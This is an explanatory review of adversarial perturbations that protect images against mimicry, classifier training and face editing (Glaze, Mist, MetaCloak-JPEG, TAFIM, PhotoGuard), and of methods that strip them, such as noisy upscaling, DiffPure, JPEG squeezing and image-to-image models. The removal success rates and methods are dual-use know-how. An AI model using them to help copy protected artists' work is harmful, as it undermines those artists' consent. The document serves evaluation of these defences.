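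| Removal method | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 26.5% | 14.2% |
| Gaussian noise alone | 25.9% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| DiffPure | 28.8% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| IMPRESS++ | 30.4% | 31.6% | 34.5% |
| Noisy upscaling | 44.5% | 40.5% | 43.5% |

DiffPure adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally removing the perturbation too. IMPRESS++ is more elaborate and needs access to the generator's internals, yet noisy upscaling worked better against all three protection tools. A forger can also try all four methods and keep the best picture each time. This raised the success rate above 50%, but that figure compares the best of four attempts with a single attempt on unprotected art.

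Glaze was weak even when nobody tried to remove it. Mimicry of Glaze-protected art succeeded 26.5% of the time in the study by Hönig's group, which calculated that the Glaze developers' study implied a rate of at most 10%. Hönig's group attributes the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning script, which an artist can't control.

Results varied widely between artists. In the votes on quality, noisy upscaling scored 66% for one artist protected by Mist and 12% for another. The judges were not artists, because most artists Hönig's group approached were reluctant to join a study that exposed weaknesses in these tools. Updated versions of Glaze and Mist also failed against noisy upscaling, although Hönig's group tested them on only one artist's work. Glaze 2.1 then added protection against the methods in the study, but the update does not protect pictures already online.

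### Protection from use as training data

An owner may also want to make pictures useless for training a classifier. One way is to give every picture with the same label a similar faint pattern, such as one tint for cats and another for dogs. The classifier learns the tint instead of the animal, so it fails on ordinary photographs, which don't have the tint.

In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) tested simple ways of removing the perturbations added by 12 protection methods. Before training a classifier on the images, they converted them to grayscale, compressed them with JPEG at quality 10 or reduced them to 2 bits per color channel. On CIFAR-10, their approach restored the classifier's accuracy to an average of 81.73%, about 38 percentage points higher than the best earlier preprocessing method. It also performed slightly better than adversarial training, which takes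 much more computation.

The best operation depended on the protection. Some contained smooth, low-frequency patterns and others fine, high-frequency ones, and this depended on the kind of network the protector had used to make them. Simple arithmetic shows why no single operation suits both. Suppose the budget is 8 gray levels:

- **A tint** that raises blue by 8 everywhere raises brightness by only 0.114 × 8, or 0.9. Grayscale conversion therefore removes almost 90% of it. JPEG rounds low frequencies least coarsely, so more of the tint can survive compression.
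- **A black-and-white checkerboard** of ±8 passes through grayscale conversion unchanged. JPEG at quality 10 erases it on flat areas, where only a checkerboard of ±20 or more survives.

Reducing color to two bits per channel leaves four levels, 85 apart. As with milder rounding, the perturbation's average shift in pixel values can remain, but rounding this coarse also adds errors of about 25 gray levels, which may mask the perturbation.

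All three operations also lower the classifier's accuracy on unprotected pictures. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* also considers protectors who anticipate the compression by using differentiable JPEG and BPDA. At the ordinary perturbation budget, these methods were not enough to restore the protection. An adaptive version designed for several operations worked much better with twice the budget, but its changes to the pictures were more visible.

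### Training a protection through JPEG

In 2021, Aneja and colleagues built JPEG compression into a protection for faces. Their network, TAFIM, adds a perturbation that makes a face-editing program return a plain colored rectangle. People can tell which program was used from the color: white for one that reconstructs and mixes faces, blue for a face swapper, and red for one that follows text instructions. TAFIM makes a perturbation in about 11 milliseconds, compared with more than 17 seconds for 100 steps of I-FGSM.

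TAFIM tested its protected pictures with real JPEG compression. At quality 30, the network trained on random qualities pushed the editing program's output closer to the white rectangle than a network trained only at quality 80. Its protection also survived compression at quality 30 followed by compression at quality 80. This second test is fairly easy, because compressing at quality 80 changes little in a picture already compressed at quality 30.

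The group also compared several differentiable replacements for rounding. Korus and Memon's sine wave gave better protection than Shin and Song's cubic or no rounding. Using real rounding in the forward pass and the sine wave's gradient in the backward pass did about as well. Reich's comparison had favored the cubic, but it left out the single sine wave and concerned attacks on a classifier.

TAFIM needs access to the editing programs in advance. It also worked on two newer programs, but both use the same face encoder as one it had trained against.

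*MetaCloak-JPEG*, from April 2026, addresses a different threat. DreamBooth can fine-tune an image generator on four to eight photographs of a person and then place that person in any scene. An earlier protection, MetaCloak, prepares for this by alternately fine-tuning a copy of the generator on the protected photographs and adjusting the perturbation against it. *MetaCloak-JPEG* adds straight-through JPEG to that loop:

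1. Apply random transformations to the current photographs, usually including JPEG, and fine-tune part of the generator on them for one step.
2. Restore the generator. Transform each photograph in four random ways and compute how to raise the generator's denoising loss, its error in removing noise.
3. Average the four gradients and change each pixel value by half a gray level in the direction of the average, staying within a budget of 8 gray levels.
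4. Repeat 200 times.

The range of JPEG qualities starts at only 95 and widens to 50–95 over the first 100 steps. Starting with mild compression is meant to keep the gradients stable.

The test used four face photographs of 256 by 256 pixels and compared the result with PhotoGuard's encoder version at the same perturbation budget. It measured denoising loss after real compression, on the assumption that a higher loss means better protection.

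| JPEG quality | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | *MetaCloak-JPEG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 95 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 90 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 85 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 75 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 70 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

*MetaCloak-JPEG* scored higher at all nine JPEG quality settings, by 0.125 on average. According to the paper's text, the gains are largest at low quality, but the largest reported gain is at quality 100 and the smallest at 60. Each figure averages only eight random draws, with standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.18. PhotoGuard scored below unprotected photographs at five of the nine settings, which suggests either that compression had removed its effect or that the measurements are too noisy to show it.

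The comparison also favors *MetaCloak-JPEG* because its perturbations are optimized to raise the denoising loss. PhotoGuard's encoder version changes the latent and does not use that loss. Nobody fine-tuned a generator with DreamBooth on the protected photographs. The test also did not include the original MetaCloak or a version without the JPEG layer, so it can't show how much the layer contributed.

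The paper calculates its "JPEG survival rate" of 91.3% by multiplying a measure of how well the perturbation keeps its direction by the share of its size that remains, then taking the square root. The product before the square root is about 0.83. Neither number measures whether the surviving perturbation still prevents imitation.

Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, give a reason to doubt denoising loss as a substitute for the real test. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on protected photographs of 20 people, four of each, with a budget of 12 gray levels. Their face score multiplies the share of generated pictures in which software finds a face by how closely the faces match the person. Lower scores mean better protection. These results are for uncompressed photographs:

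| Protection | Face score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | – |
| PhotoGuard | 0.151 | 4 |
| ACE | 0.185 | 34 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.311 | 92 |
| MetaCloak | 0.331 | 1,667 |
| Park and colleagues' own | 0.061 | 1 |

PhotoGuard protected people much better than Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak, both of which work by raising the denoising loss. A protection that raises that loss more than PhotoGuard does could still be worse at preventing imitation.

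### Was it the first?

Shin and Song made perturbations robust to JPEG in 2017 by sending gradients through a differentiable version of it, although *MetaCloak-JPEG* claims that no work before it had done so. Addad and colleagues attacked a JPEG defense through an approximation of JPEG in 2018, and Aneja and colleagues used differentiable JPEG to protect faces in 2021. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggested adding Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG to PhotoGuard, and asked how many rounds of protection and removal people wanted to go through.

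A narrower claim to be the first to use straight-through rounding in JPEG for this purpose is not much stronger, because Athalye and colleagues' 2018 attack on JPEG used nearly the same gradient. The combination of this gradient with MetaCloak's training loop and a gradually widening range of JPEG quality settings may be new.

### Other ways to remove a protection

Optimizing a perturbation to survive JPEG compression moves it into frequencies that JPEG rounds finely. This does not particularly protect the perturbation against a generative model that redraws the picture, because such a model can replace coarse patterns as well as fine ones.

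*DP^2-VL* (2026) protects private photographs against models that process images and text. Part of the protection survived JPEG compression, though quality 50 weakened it more than quality 75. DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations, weakened it more noticeably than JPEG did. Running DiffPure for more than 100 steps helped little, perhaps because the extra steps also removed details that identify the people in the photographs.

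The ranking of protections can change with the removal method. In Park's test without any removal, PhotoGuard protected faces far better than another tool, CAAT. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) compared the same two after a diffusion model had cleaned the images, and CAAT protected better. Generated faces were scored on their similarity to the real person, so lower scores mean better protection. CAAT scored 0.585 and PhotoGuard 0.606. The paper's own method, designed to resist such cleaning, scored 0.548, a modest improvement.

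Researchers who propose new protections usually report that the protections survive common image operations. *DIA* (2025), which protects against editing, reports only minor losses after JPEG compression, after cropping and resizing, and after treatment with a cleaning tool called Adverse Cleaner. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) also tests noise, blur and upscaling, and reports robustness. Its published scores come from CLIP-IQA, an automatic measure of image quality that doesn't measure whether a generated face still resembles the person.

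Independent tests have been less favorable. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected images to ordinary image-to-image models with a simple text prompt. In eight case studies covering six protection schemes, this removed the protection, worked better than existing specialized methods, and kept the images useful to the person copying them.

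Park and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can remove protective perturbations from pictures with an off-the-shelf generative model, but they trained their protection to withstand only JPEG, resizing and added noise, which take an attacker almost no effort.
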